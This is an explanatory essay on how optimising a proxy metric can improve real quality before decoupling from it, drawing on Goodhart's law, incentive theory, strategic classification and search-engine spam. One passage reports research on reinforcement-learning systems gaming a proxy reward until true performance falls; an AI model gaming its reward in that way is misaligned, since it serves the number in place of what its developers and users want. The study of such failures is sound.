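# How a metric can improve real quality before decoupling from it

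## What the pattern is and the terms it needs

Companies, governments and AI developers often guide their decisions by a number that stands for something they care about but cannot easily measure. Efforts to raise the number can improve what it stands for at first, then stop improving it even as the number keeps rising. For example, the owner of a small website might tell an employee to get the site higher in search results. The employee starts with the obvious faults, rewriting page titles that describe nothing and speeding up pages that take ten seconds to load. These changes raise the site's ranking and help its visitors. Once the faults are fixed, the employee buys links from other websites. Search engines treat links as a sign of worth, so the ranking rises again, but the pages are no better.

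The search position in this story is a *metric*, or proxy, which is a measured number that stands for quality and that people or machines try to raise. *Quality*, or the true objective, is what the metric's owner wants, here a site that is useful to its visitors. Quality depends on the owner, so someone who wants visitors and does not care whether the site helps them might consider the bought links money well spent.

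*Optimisation pressure* is the effort, selection or training that goes into raising the metric. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a simple model in which a regulator cannot see how good each possible state of the world is, so the regulator accepts only states that score above some threshold on a metric. An employer who raises the test score needed for an interview from 60 to 90 increases the pressure without asking applicants to do anything new.

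An *improvement* is a change that raises the metric by raising quality. *Gaming* is a change that raises the metric without raising quality, whatever the intent. An employee who buys links in the sincere belief that they help readers is still gaming the ranking. *Decoupling* is the stage at which further rises in the metric no longer bring rises in quality. Some cases also have a *turning point*, the amount of optimisation pressure at which quality is highest and after which it falls. Pushing a metric past that point is *overoptimisation*.

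### Slower gains, a stall or a fall

People who complain that a metric has gone bad may mean that quality is still rising but more slowly than the metric, that quality has stalled, or that it is falling. The difference matters to whoever is paying for the work. Manheim and Garrabrant group the last two together when they describe further optimisation as "ineffective or harmful".

Suppose the website's owner asks a panel of visitors to rate the site out of 100 each time its search ranking goes up a notch. Ratings of 50, 60, 65 and 67 show slowing gains. The site is still improving, and the only issue is whether the improvement is worth the effort. Ratings of 50, 60, 60 and 60 show a stall, so the later work was wasted but did no damage. Ratings of 50, 60, 55 and 45 show that the site has become worse than it was at the start, and the owner should consider undoing some of the changes. Only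 this last series has a turning point, around the second rating.

Each outcome also needs its own evidence. To show that gains are slowing, the owner has to measure quality at several levels of pressure. Ranking places and visitor ratings are in different units, so "more slowly" can only mean that ratings rise less for each place gained than they did earlier.

Establishing a stall requires readings precise enough to rule out any gain the owner would care about. If the panel has only eight people and the average does not move, the panel may be too small to detect a gain.

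An owner can detect a fall only with a rating from the middle of the period. An owner who has only a rating of 50 from the start and 55 from the end will see a modest success, and cannot know that the rating was 70 halfway through. The owner also has to rule out other reasons for the drop, such as new, fussier visitors.

### Where the idea comes from

Goodhart's law, the best-known saying about metrics under pressure, started as a joke about monetary policy. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that as an economist at the Bank of England around 1970, he helped estimate how much money the public would want to hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked quite stable, both for a narrow measure of money, M1, and for a broad one, £M3, which included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred £M3 as its main gauge, and used the apparent stability as one argument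 for dropping direct limits on bank lending and relying on interest rates instead.

The new regime began in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the relationship broke down within a couple of years of Goodhart's estimate. Goodhart attributes much of the breakdown to the new regime, though critics blamed lax policy. The regime encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering much better rates. Some borrowers could arguably even profit by taking out a loan and putting the money straight back into a bank deposit, which increases the measured money supply without financing anything. The relationship for M1 held up.

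Goodhart noticed that estimates of this kind also went wrong abroad, in most developed countries, between 1972 and 1974. The worst failure was almost always in whichever measure of money the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator. He based what he calls a "jocular footnote" on this observation, for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. In the wording Manheim and Garrabrant give, a statistical pattern that economists have observed "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it to control the economy.

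A scheme nicknamed the corset also distorted £M3. The Bank used it on and off from late 1973 to restrain the growth of interest-bearing deposits, and banks learned to route business around the measured deposits. When the corset ended in the summer of 1980, Goodhart and his colleagues forecast that returning business would raise £M3 by a little over 2% in a month. It rose by nearly 5%, which showed that they had underestimated how much business the metric had been missing.

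Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, reached a similar view of social statistics, and Manheim and Garrabrant note that he arguably did so first. His claim, now called Campbell's law, is that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more apt it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it ...". One of Campbell's examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police department solves. Where the rate mattered enough, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to many other unsolved burglaries. This raised the clearance rate but made justice worse, because the burglar was punished less and some of the confessions were probably false.

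The version of Goodhart's law that most people quote comes from the anthropologist Strathern (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *'Improving ratings'*, the paper in which it appears, studied the spread of audit through British higher education and argued that audit takes on a life of its own and endangers the work it is supposed to check. McIntyre (2000) credits her, following the scholar Keith Hoskin, with restating the law more briefly and more generally.

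All of these statements describe breakdown, and none covers a period when working on the number does real good. A reader who knew only the sayings could easily conclude that a target ruins a metric immediately. Strathern's sentence is about how well the measure works, not about quality. An exam can stop separating strong students from weak ones because the whole class has learned the material, which makes it a poor measure even though the target has succeeded. Campbell did grant that achievement tests may be valuable indicators while teachers are aiming at general competence, but that describes a test before anyone teaches to it, not the first gains once they do.

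Manheim and Garrabrant get closer, since they discuss a metric "which can be used to improve a system" and which somebody then uses too much. In machine learning, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) describe the early phase explicitly in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for what it does. The reward rarely captures everything the designers want, so it is a metric like any other, usually called the *proxy reward*. Karwowski and colleagues expect optimisation of the proxy to "initially lead to improvements on the true objective" until the correlation between the two breaks down, after which more optimisation should make matters worse. They attribute both phases to Goodhart's law, although Goodhart's own wording contains only the second.

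They also distinguish this pattern from reward gaming in general. They use "reward gaming" for any case in which a system finds an unintended way to increase its reward, and a rise in quality followed by a fall is one instance. The fall occurred in 19.3% of their simulated experiments, so it is not inevitable, but it is common enough to worry about.

### Four ways the link can break

Why the metric stopped tracking quality is a separate question from what happens to quality. Manheim and Garrabrant sort the causes into four kinds, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

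Regressional failure is the least dramatic. Anyone who picks the highest scores also picks the luckiest ones. An employer tests 500 applicants and hires the top scorer, who is probably very able and probably also had a good morning and some friendly questions. In the paper's simple model the metric equals quality plus random noise that follows a bell curve:

M = G + noise

M is the metric and G is the goal, which is quality. Suppose an applicant's score is the sum of ability and luck. If both follow bell curves with the same spread, and luck is independent of ability and averages zero, then an applicant who scores 20 points above average will typically be 10 points above average in ability. Raising the cutoff score still selects more able applicants, but their average ability rises only half as much as their average score. Some gap between gains in score and gains in ability occurs with any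 imperfect metric.

In an extremal failure, the pressure moves the metric into a range where its old relationship to quality no longer holds. Height is an advantage in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. In the first, the relationship was always more complicated than assumed, but the difference was too small to notice in ordinary cases. In the second, the relationship itself changes past a certain point. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so the measured speed no longer predicts the damage well.

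Causal failure comes from the intervention itself. A developer who finds a windy site and covers it with windmills may alter the wind enough to invalidate measurements that were correct before building. Manheim and Garrabrant also give the case of a teacher who drills a class in test-taking skills. Those skills partly explained why the same students did well on two different tests, so after the drilling, results on one test will probably predict results on the other less well. The drilling doesn't necessarily leave the students worse off, but extreme amounts can help less than moderate ones, and still more can be counterproductive. In the crudest version, a teacher changes the grades in the records.

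Adversarial failure takes a second party with aims of its own. The standard story is set in colonial India, where British authorities supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras. Some people bred cobras to collect it, and the place ended up with more snakes than before. Manheim and Garrabrant are careful to call the history supposed, but their notation for it is useful. Write G_A for what the breeder wanted before the reward and M_R for the regulator's metric, the count of dead snakes. After the reward, the breeder wants

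G_A + M_R

The regulator's real goal, fewer live cobras, is not part of that sum. An adversary can also act without a reward from the regulator, as long as he knows which metric the other side will use. For example, college basketball players sometimes exaggerate their height because they know that scouts prefer tall men.

These causes can lead to different outcomes. Normally distributed luck on its own slows the gains in quality but never reverses them, so an employer whose only problem is this kind of luck should still hire the top scorer, but expect performance somewhat below the score. Altering grades leaves learning unchanged, so quality stalls. Pushing a metric into an extreme range can lower quality, and the cobra reward, if the story is true, left the authorities worse off than if they had done nothing.

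The kinds often occur together. Manheim and Garrabrant classify the ordinary cobra effect as a causal failure that an agent brings about in response to an incentive, and the employee who buys links fits that description quite well. The links raise the ranking without changing the pages, and the employee buys them because the owner asked for a higher ranking.

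## Sorting the ways to raise a metric into improvement and gaming

The employee in the website example fixed the slow pages before buying links because the fixes took less work for the same gain in score. When nobody has looked after a site for years, the worst faults are still there, and a few hours of honest work can raise its score a lot. Google, in *Target visitors or search engines?* (2006), told website owners that design that suits visitors also suits search engines. But people tend to fix the big faults first, so each hour of repairs raises the score less than the one before, until an hour of gaming would raise it more.

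### When gaming becomes the better use of an hour

Suppose the website's owner now does all the work alone and looks only at the metric. The metric and quality both start at 0. After x hours of improvement, the owner has added

10√x

points to each. The square root makes the returns diminish: the first hour adds 10 points, the second about 4, and the twenty-fifth only 1.01. Each hour of gaming adds 1 point to the metric and takes 0.5 from quality, perhaps because the people who sell the links want advertisements on the owner's pages in return.

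An owner who wants the highest possible metric spends each hour on whichever activity raises it more. After x hours of improvement, further improvement raises the metric by 5/√x points an hour, the slope of 10√x. Gaming raises it by 1 point an hour, so the two rates are equal at x = 25. Until then, an owner who cares nothing for visitors acts the same as one who cares a great deal, and the metric and quality both reach 50. The twenty-sixth hour of improvement would add only 0.99 points, so the owner spends every later hour on gaming. After 65 hours, 40 of them spent on gaming, the metric is 50 + 40 = 90 and quality is 50 − 20 = 30.

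If the owner had spent all 65 hours on improvement, the metric and quality would both be about 81. Compared with that, gaming raised the metric by 9 points and lowered quality by 51.

If gaming adds 2 points an hour, the owner switches to it when 5/√x = 2, which is after 6.25 hours, and quality peaks at 25.

| Hours worked | Metric, gaming adds 1 | Quality, gaming adds 1 | Metric, gaming adds 2 | Quality, gaming adds 2 |
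|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 6.25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 25 | 50 | 50 | 62.5 | 15.6 |
| 65 | 90 | 30 | 142.5 | −4.4 |

When gaming is easier, the owner switches to it sooner and quality peaks lower. If gaming adds g points an hour, the owner switches after 25/g² hours and quality peaks at 50/g, so doubling g cuts the time before the switch to a quarter and halves peak quality. By hour 65, the site with the higher metric has lower quality than the other site, and lower quality than it had before the owner started work.

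How much gaming harms quality doesn't affect when the owner switches to it, because the owner isn't looking at quality. If gaming were harmless, quality would stall at 50. If each hour of gaming lowered quality by 2 points, quality would fall to −30 by hour 65. The metric would follow the same line to 90 in both cases, so nobody could tell them apart from the metric alone.

The result also depends on the starting point. If a previous owner had already put in the first 25 hours of repairs, the new one would game from the first day, with no good period beforehand. A target that worked well at a neglected organisation may therefore not work as well at a well-run one.

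Real cases are more complicated because gaming usually has diminishing returns too, and the risk of a penalty makes it less attractive. Many people also have scruples about gaming, or don't know that they could game the metric until somebody offers to sell them a way to do it.

### Work that nobody measures

Quality can also fall without trickery, if people move their hours from work that doesn't count towards the metric to work that does. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied this using the debate over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop developing pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

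Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with no care is worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that, among contracts that pay a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured performance, the best one sets the bonus to zero. The contractor finds working on speed and working on care equally tiring, so any bonus for speed, however small, is a reason to spend every hour on speed and none on care. Without a bonus, the contractor has no reason to prefer either and is willing to divide the time as the homeowner likes.

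The result holds even for a contractor who doesn't mind uncertain pay. That was new, since economists had usually explained weak incentives by workers' dislike of risk. But it requires strong assumptions. The contractor must be able to swap hours freely between the two tasks and be willing to do a fair amount of work for a fixed wage, and taking no care at all must mean neglecting something essential. Under those conditions, the bonus doesn't help even at first.

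Holmstrom and Milgrom also work out what happens when the tasks are not such perfect substitutes. Take a teacher whose work on basic skills shows up exactly in test scores, while work on thinking skills doesn't show up at all. The best bonus for an hour of basic skills is then

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of another hour on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of another hour on thinking skills. The two C terms describe how the teacher's cost of effort changes, and their ratio is the amount of thinking-skills teaching that an extra hour on basics displaces. Suppose another hour of either is worth 10. If an extra hour on basics displaces half an hour on thinking skills, the best bonus is 5. If it instead makes thinking skills easier to teach and so adds half an hour on them, the best bonus is 15. If it displaces more than an hour, the best bonus is below zero, even though basic skills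 are worth teaching and the test measures them perfectly.

The two sides in the teacher-pay argument disagree about a factual question, namely what happens to the rest of a teacher's work when pay depends on one part of it. The formula depends on whether doing one kind of teaching makes the other easier for the teacher, and it isn't enough that pupils learn more from the two together.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer can sometimes avoid the problem by giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong bonuses, and the rest to another. They admit that this often won't be possible, since one worker can't supply the speed and another the care in the same piece of work.

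### Scoring rules that make honest work pay

An evaluator who can measure several things can also choose how much each one counts. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, asked when choosing these weights is enough to get people to do the work the evaluator wants. Their main example is a teacher who grades students on a test and on homework. Students can raise both marks by studying, or raise only one by cheating on the test or copying the homework from the internet.

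Suppose an hour of study raises a student's test and homework marks by 2 units each, while an hour of cheating raises only the test mark, by 3 units, and an hour of copying raises only the homework mark, also by 3. If only the test counted, students would do better to cheat. But matching what an hour of study does for both marks would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all. A teacher who balances the two marks properly can therefore make studying the best use of a student's time, although it isn't the fastest way to raise either mark.

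If a dishonest hour were worth 5 units, 24 minutes of cheating and 24 of copying would replace the hour of study, with 12 minutes to spare. No choice of weights could then make studying the better strategy, and neither could any more elaborate rule under which better marks never lower the grade.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this comparison is sufficient in general. An evaluator can get people to choose a given mix of effort exactly when no other mix takes less effort and does at least as well on every score. If any rule of this kind works, a simple weighted sum works too, and its weights can be calculated efficiently. The same reasoning supports ranking restaurants on a review site by both ratings and number of visits. A restaurant can buy fake versions of either, but better food raises both at once.

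Which weights are suitable depends on how much time people have to spend, though whether suitable weights exist does not. In the classroom example, studying is the best choice only while extra work on either mark raises the grade by no more than twice as much as the same work on the other. If the test mark is close to its ceiling and the homework mark still has room to rise, a student with more hours to spend will start copying homework, under a grading scheme that worked when students had less time. A fixed metric can therefore fail as people put more effort into raising it, even when different weights would still have worked.

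All of this assumes that the teacher knows how much each kind of effort adds to each mark, and that students calculate perfectly and have no objection to cheating. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes part of this by allowing for people who don't fully know the scoring rule or which of their actions affect which scores. It also covers pass marks, where people work until they are reasonably sure of passing, whereas Kleinberg and Raghavan's students always want a higher score.

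### Why the sorting needs knowledge of causes

Kleinberg and Raghavan's teacher already knows that studying is the good kind of effort, but often nobody knows which kind is good. *Strategic Classification* (2015), an early paper on how people respond to automated decisions, avoided the question by treating such responses as gaming, even when they were honest and within the rules. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the difference between improvement and gaming in terms of cause and effect.

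Their example is a software company that favours job applicants who have contributed to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to write. Applicants find out and contribute more. If contributing makes people better programmers, this is improvement. If good programmers are simply more likely to contribute, the extra contributions don't make anyone more skilled, and this is gaming. The company would see the same link between contributions and skill in its records in both cases.

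Miller and colleagues judge a scoring rule by its average effect:

improvement = average quality after people respond to the rule − average quality without it

If the result is above zero, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. The result applies to the rule as a whole, so some applicants may be gaming even under a rule that encourages improvement.

They then prove that anyone who can reliably design rules that pass must already have worked out what causes what. Suppose a method always finds a rule that raises quality if one exists, and correctly reports failure if none does. We run it on the company's data, specifying that applicants can freely change their contributions but nothing else. If the method finds a rule, contributing must build skill. If it reports failure, skill must lead to contributing. Repeating this for every pair of linked factors would produce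 a complete map of causes. Correlations alone can't in general provide such a map, so the method must rely on causal knowledge from another source.

The proof assumes that people respond at least roughly in their own interest and that every cause is usable, meaning that some change to it would raise its effect on average. Miller and colleagues stress that they haven't shown the task to be impossible. For example, the company could experiment by paying a random half of its trainees to contribute for six months and then testing everyone's programming. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes later methods for getting this knowledge through ongoing experiments, or by treating each published scoring rule as a natural experiment. These methods predict amounts and don't cover yes-or-no decisions.

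A good metric can include things that do not cause quality. Miller and colleagues give an example in which the score depends only on a consequence of quality and people still improve. In the hiring case, this could happen if applicants found it easier to both study and contribute than to contribute without studying. Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher deserved a larger bonus for much the same reason.

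### Questions to ask about a proposed change

Someone deciding whether to approve a change can start by asking whether it would be worth making if the metric did not exist. In its 2005 guidelines, Google suggested that website owners ask themselves, "Would I do this if search engines didn't exist?" An owner would still want to speed up a page that takes ten seconds to load, but almost nobody would still buy links.

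A "no" doesn't settle the matter, though. In *Improved SEO documentation galore!*, Cutts, who was one of the guidelines' main authors, explains why Google changed its advice from making pages "for users" to making them "primarily for users". Some readers had taken the old wording to forbid any work done only for search engines. Cutts thinks some of that work is perfectly fine. For instance, a sitemap lists a site's pages and is never seen by visitors, but it helps the search engine find pages it might have missed.

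The next step is to write down how the change is supposed to improve quality and look for evidence of each step. With the sitemap, the search engine finds a page it had missed, someone looking for that subject lands on it, and the page answers their question. The owner can check each of these steps. With bought links, the steps end at the higher ranking. Some plausible steps fail in practice. Plenty of employers would expect a reward for punctuality to make their staff more productive, but Miller and colleagues cite evidence that it doesn't.

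It also helps to ask who or what is harmed by raising the metric. The owner pays for the links, but people who click on the site instead of a better one are also worse off, without having agreed to it. Work that nobody measures can suffer too, as the contractor's attention to detail did. A school that cuts science to add reading lessons may really be teaching its pupils to read better, but whether the school has improved depends on what its owners wanted from the science.

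Gaming sometimes harms the people being assessed. Kleinberg and Raghavan recount the writer Virginia Eubanks's example of a child-welfare tool that counts a family's use of public services, such as food stamps, towards its risk score. Parents who fear being labelled high-risk could lower their score by giving up food stamps. This deceives nobody, but it does not make the child safer, the family goes without the help, and no parent would do it if the score did not exist. It counts as gaming under the definition used here, but the fault lies with whoever designed the score. Miller and colleagues similarly note that "gaming" usually means behaviour that is bad from the point of view of whoever runs the system, and that people may have legitimate reasons to want some control over decisions about them.

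### Practising the format of an exam

Exam preparation is harder to sort. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote a passage from Daniel Koretz's book *Measuring Up* that lists seven kinds: working more effectively, teaching more, working harder, reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating. Supporters of high-stakes tests want the first three, and nobody defends cheating. Reallocation, alignment and coaching fall in between.

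Popham (1991), in *Appropriateness of Teachers' Test-Preparation Practices*, proposed that test preparation should never raise pupils' scores without also raising their mastery of the subject. If a test sets out all its addition problems in vertical columns, he objects to practising only vertical sums, because pupils are then less likely to be able to apply the skill elsewhere. He approves of practice that mixes columns, rows and story problems. This is his judgement as an educator, and he gives no measurements to support it. The case against narrow practice is clearest in an extreme hypothetical example from ASCD's *Teaching to the Test*, in which a teacher prepares pupils for a question about Gloria, who has 14 pears and eats 3, by giving them one about Joe, who has 14 bananas and eats 3.

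Popham also approves of short lessons in test-taking, such as how to divide up the time or when to guess. This is hard to reconcile with his own rule, since a pupil who learns to watch the clock may gain marks without learning any arithmetic. He argues that the lessons are brief and make scores reflect more accurately what pupils know. That seems reasonable for a child who has never seen a multiple-choice question and would otherwise score too low. But the child hasn't learned more arithmetic, and a school shouldn't report the higher score as if they had. Further lessons also soon stop raising scores, and three weeks of them would take time from the subject itself.

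The answer also depends on what the exam is for. If a trainee interpreter's exam consists of interpreting a speech, practising the exam format is practice for the job.

Even people given the same rule apply it differently. Popham described his standards to 172 teachers, administrators and school board members and asked them to judge five kinds of test preparation. Depending on the group, 52% to 83% accepted practice limited to the test's own format, which he had ruled out, and 6% to 36% accepted practice with questions copied from the current test, which he called cheating.

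A school can settle some of these disputes by giving its pupils the same sums in a layout they haven't practised. If they have improved on the vertical sums but not on the others, the practice has taught them the layout.

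## Search ranking from useful optimisation to spam

A search engine has to predict which of millions of pages will help someone who has typed two or three words. It uses signals, which are features of a page that a computer can measure and that tend to go with usefulness. Early engines relied mainly on the words on the page. A page that mentions "used car parts" several times is probably about used car parts, as long as its author wrote it for people looking for them.

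By 1997, ranking pages by matching words was working badly, as Brin and Page explained in *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual Web search engine* (1998). The World Wide Web Worm, an early engine, covered about 110,000 pages and documents in 1994. Three years later, the operators of the largest engines claimed to cover up to 100 million, but people still looked only at the first few tens of results. Matching words also favoured very short pages that contained the query and little else. One major engine returned a page with a picture of Bill Clinton and a three-word insult when someone searched for his name. Only one of the four leading commercial engines returned its own page in the top ten results for a search for its name.

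None of those failures needed anyone to cheat. But Brin and Page added that some advertisers were already taking steps to mislead the engines.

### Links as votes

Brin and Page's prototype, which they called Google, also counted links. Their PageRank score treats a link from one page to another as a vote, and a vote counts for more if it comes from a page that itself has a high score and few other links. The score of page A is

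PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × (PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ))

T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to A, C(T) is the number of links on page T, and d is usually 0.85. A page with a score of 10 and five links therefore adds 0.85 × 10/5 = 1.7 to the score of each page it links to. Since every score depends on other scores, the computer recalculates them all repeatedly until they barely change. For 26 million pages, the calculation took a few hours on an ordinary workstation.

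A page's PageRank can also be pictured as how often a bored person would land on it by clicking links at random and occasionally jumping to a random page.

Google also used the wording of links. If many people link to a page with the words "cheap flights to Oslo", the page is probably about cheap flights to Oslo, even if it contains only pictures. Brin and Page found that such wording often described a page more accurately than the page itself did.

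Links were informative because people made them for reasons other than search ranking. Someone who added a link in 1997 usually thought the page was worth a visit, and Brin and Page reasoned that Yahoo's homepage was unlikely to link to a bad or broken page. But links are a consequence of a page's quality, so its owner can add links to it without improving the page.

A site owner could raise a page's score by creating other pages that link to it, because the formula gives even a page with no incoming links a score of 0.15. If a shop owner sets up 1,000 empty pages that each contain one link to the shop, and the engine indexes them all, they add 1,000 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 127.5 to the shop's score, while the average page scores about 1. Brin and Page described a variation that gives the starting amount only to a chosen page or group of pages, and thought it could make deliberate manipulation nearly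 impossible. The empty pages would then have no score to pass on, but the owner could still pay a respected site for a link, and the formula gives a bought link the same weight as a freely given one.

### Google's case for honest optimisation

Search engine optimisation (SEO) means changing a site so that it ranks higher. In Google's *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012), Cutts, who ran the company's work against spam, argued that SEO can be constructive. It can make pages faster and easier to find, and make sites easier to use and easier for the search engine to crawl, which means to find and read automatically. It also includes checking which words people search for, since specialists often describe their work in jargon that other people wouldn't type. For example, a furniture maker that advertises only "modular seating solutions" can help customers find its sofas by adding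 the word "sofa" to its site.

This is Google's judgement, and the post includes no measurements to support it. Google also had reasons to sound encouraging, since it depends on site owners to keep their pages readable by its software and was announcing a new penalty in the same post. Still, most of the claims are plausible because they describe how the change affects visitors.

Unlike most metrics, search rank can't rise for everyone at once. If ten furniture makers all speed up their pages and add the word "sofa", they may stay in the same order even though their customers are better off. An owner who sees no gain in rank may then wrongly conclude that the repairs were wasted.

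### Keyword stuffing, bought links and content farms

Once site owners knew that search engines counted words and links, some supplied both in bulk. Keyword stuffing means repeating the words of a query far more often than any reader needs. Link schemes include buying links, swapping them and setting up sites only to link to others. Search Engine Land's *Google Launches "Penguin Update" Targeting Webspam In Search Results* lists other tricks, such as cloaking, in which a site shows the search engine a different page from the one visitors see. Some of these methods predated Google, but in 2012 they still worked often enough to make honest optimisers feel foolish for advising against them.

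Content farms are harder to classify. They look up what people search for and publish a cheaply made page on each subject, thousands at a time. Such a page may use the right words a normal number of times and have no paid links. It may even answer the question, though not as well as a page it has pushed down the rankings.

Google responded with two large changes to its ranking. Panda, introduced in 2011, was meant to lower the rank of low-quality sites, including content farms. Penguin, introduced in April 2012, targeted sites that broke Google's guidelines with tricks like keyword stuffing and link schemes. Google published the share of queries affected by Penguin and by the first version of Panda, and separately reported the effect of extending Panda to other languages.

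| Change | Languages | Share of queries affected |
|---|---|---|
| Panda, first version (2011) | English | about 12% |
| Panda, extended (August 2011) | Most others, except Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 6–9% |
| Penguin (April 2012) | English | 3.1% |
| Penguin (April 2012) | German, Chinese, Arabic | about 3% |
| Penguin (April 2012) | Polish | 5% |

For Penguin, a query counts if its results changed enough for a regular user to notice. The table therefore shows how widely Google intervened, but not whether the new results were better or how much spam there was, since one bad page among ten results might or might not produce a noticeable change. Google said its own evaluations found better results after Panda. It attributed the higher Polish figure to some languages having more spam.

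A month before Penguin, Cutts spoke of a coming penalty for "over-optimization". He withdrew the word when the change arrived, telling Search Engine Land that it blurred the distinction between legitimate SEO and spam. One owner can spend a thousand hours making pages faster and clearer without doing anything Penguin was meant to punish, while another can buy links on the first afternoon. The hours spent on optimisation are therefore a poor guide to whether a site has passed its turning point, unless the owner also has no real improvements left to make.

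Google would not say which signals Penguin used, because it did not want to "give people a way to game our search results". This secrecy also makes it harder for honest site owners to know what to fix. It doesn't stop people from learning by trial, because anyone can see which pages rank highest and copy them.

### Ranking contests between authors

This is hard to study on the live web because pages, competitors and the ranking rule all change at once. Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, held contests instead. They gave 52 students 31 search queries, such as "cheap internet", and asked them to write texts of up to 150 words that would rank highly. Five students usually competed on each query, over eight rounds. After each round, the students saw the ranking and all the competing texts but never learned how the ranking worked. Higher places earned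 extra credit towards the exam.

The students who lost made their texts more like the winners' texts. Raifer and colleagues show with a mathematical model that this is a sensible strategy for someone who knows only the ranking rule's results. The last winning text is the best available evidence of what ranks highly, so losers should imitate it and winners should change nothing. The pattern was regular enough that software without access to the rule could predict which texts would win or lose the next round with 88% accuracy, compared with 75% for guessing that every text would lose. Both figures exclude queries on which the previous winner won again.

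Five paid annotators then judged whether each text met the need behind the query. The share of relevant texts generally fell over the eight rounds. Keyword stuffing mostly declined until the fifth round and then gradually increased. The organisers had raised the stakes in that round because many students weren't updating their texts. Until then, everyone except the winner of a query had received a third of a point. Afterwards, the top three received a point, two thirds and a third, and the rest received nothing. The effort model in the previous section would predict more stuffing at higher stakes, though Raifer and colleagues offer their explanation only as a hypothesis.

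The fall in relevance is weaker evidence than it looks. Every student started with an example of a relevant text, and in the first two rounds most of them hardly changed it. The organisers then altered the ranking to reward texts that differed from the example. Students responded by adding noise and irrelevant material, so some of the decline probably came from that rule. Students also had little room to improve their texts early on, because the example was already good.

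In a follow-up experiment, Goren and colleagues (2020) found a real early gain. Their paper, *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification*, describes a program that replaces one sentence of a text with one from a higher-ranked text. They tested it on 113 student texts from the earlier contests, excluding any that annotators had marked as low-quality or stuffed. One version was trained only to raise the ranking, and another was also trained to keep the text coherent.

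| | Average rank (1 is best) | Judged relevant | Judged high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text left unchanged | 3.25 | 82.3% | 100% |
| One sentence replaced, for rank only | 2.58 | 98.2% | 97.3% |
| One sentence replaced, for rank and coherence | 2.67 | 99.1% | 98.2% |

Even the version trained only for rank made many previously irrelevant texts relevant. The gains in rank and relevance were statistically significant, while the small losses in quality were not. But the borrowed sentences came from competitors, so someone who read all five texts would have learned nothing new.

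Goren and colleagues also tested the version of the program trained for both aims, entering it in live contests on 15 queries. Its first edit improved its texts' average rank from 3.13 to 2.67, while relevance stayed at 87%. They had designed it for a single edit but let it continue for two more rounds. The share of its texts that annotators judged to be of high quality fell each time, from 100% before the first edit to 93% after it and about 85% after the second. One cause was that the program could insert a sentence the text already contained. It checked whether a new sentence fitted its neighbours, but a duplicate could pass that check. With only 15 queries, Goren and colleagues did not test whether these changes were larger than would be expected by chance.

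In the same contests, quality rose for one group, the texts from the 2017 competition that the organisers had planted among the new ones. The share of these that were high quality rose from 40% to 77% between the first two rounds. Goren and colleagues attribute this to heavy ranking penalties for poor texts in 2017, but Raifer and colleagues describe a milder rule, under which a stuffed text had an even chance of dropping one place. Selection probably also explains part of the rise. The program had been given a high-quality planted text for each query, so the remaining texts started out worse than average.

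Later contests gave mixed results. Students in *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) tried to rank well for several queries at once, some with the help of AI writing tools. They found this harder when a neural network produced the ranking than when a conventional system based on listed features did. Language models replaced the students in *CSP* (2025), and the quality grades of their texts tended to fall over 30 rounds, but only marginally. In *RLRF* (2025), models trained on feedback from the ranking system began with texts that scored higher on relevance than those of untrained models. This advantage had shrunk by the thirtieth round because all the competitors had moved towards similar, highly relevant texts. So long competition does not have to ruin the texts if the ranking rewards something close to what readers want.

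Still, relevant results serve a reader poorly if they all repeat the same text. *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) looked for the same copying on the real web and found that lower-ranked pages became more like pages that had previously ranked first, but it had no direct evidence that these changes were attempts to rank higher.

### A year of product-review searches

The most detailed study of the live web is *Is Google Getting Worse?* by Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024). They searched Bing, DuckDuckGo and Google for reviews of 7,392 kinds of product, using queries such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", and saved the top 20 results each time. They did this once in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. Google's results came through Startpage, a privacy service that passes them on. DuckDuckGo's results were extremely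 similar to Bing's, so the study is closer to a comparison of two engines than of three.

For comparison, the researchers ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research engine that searches a fixed collection of 200 million popular web pages and ranks them only by their words, using the BM25 formula. Almost nobody optimises pages for ChatNoir, so its results give some idea of what a search engine returns when site owners aren't trying to rank higher on it.

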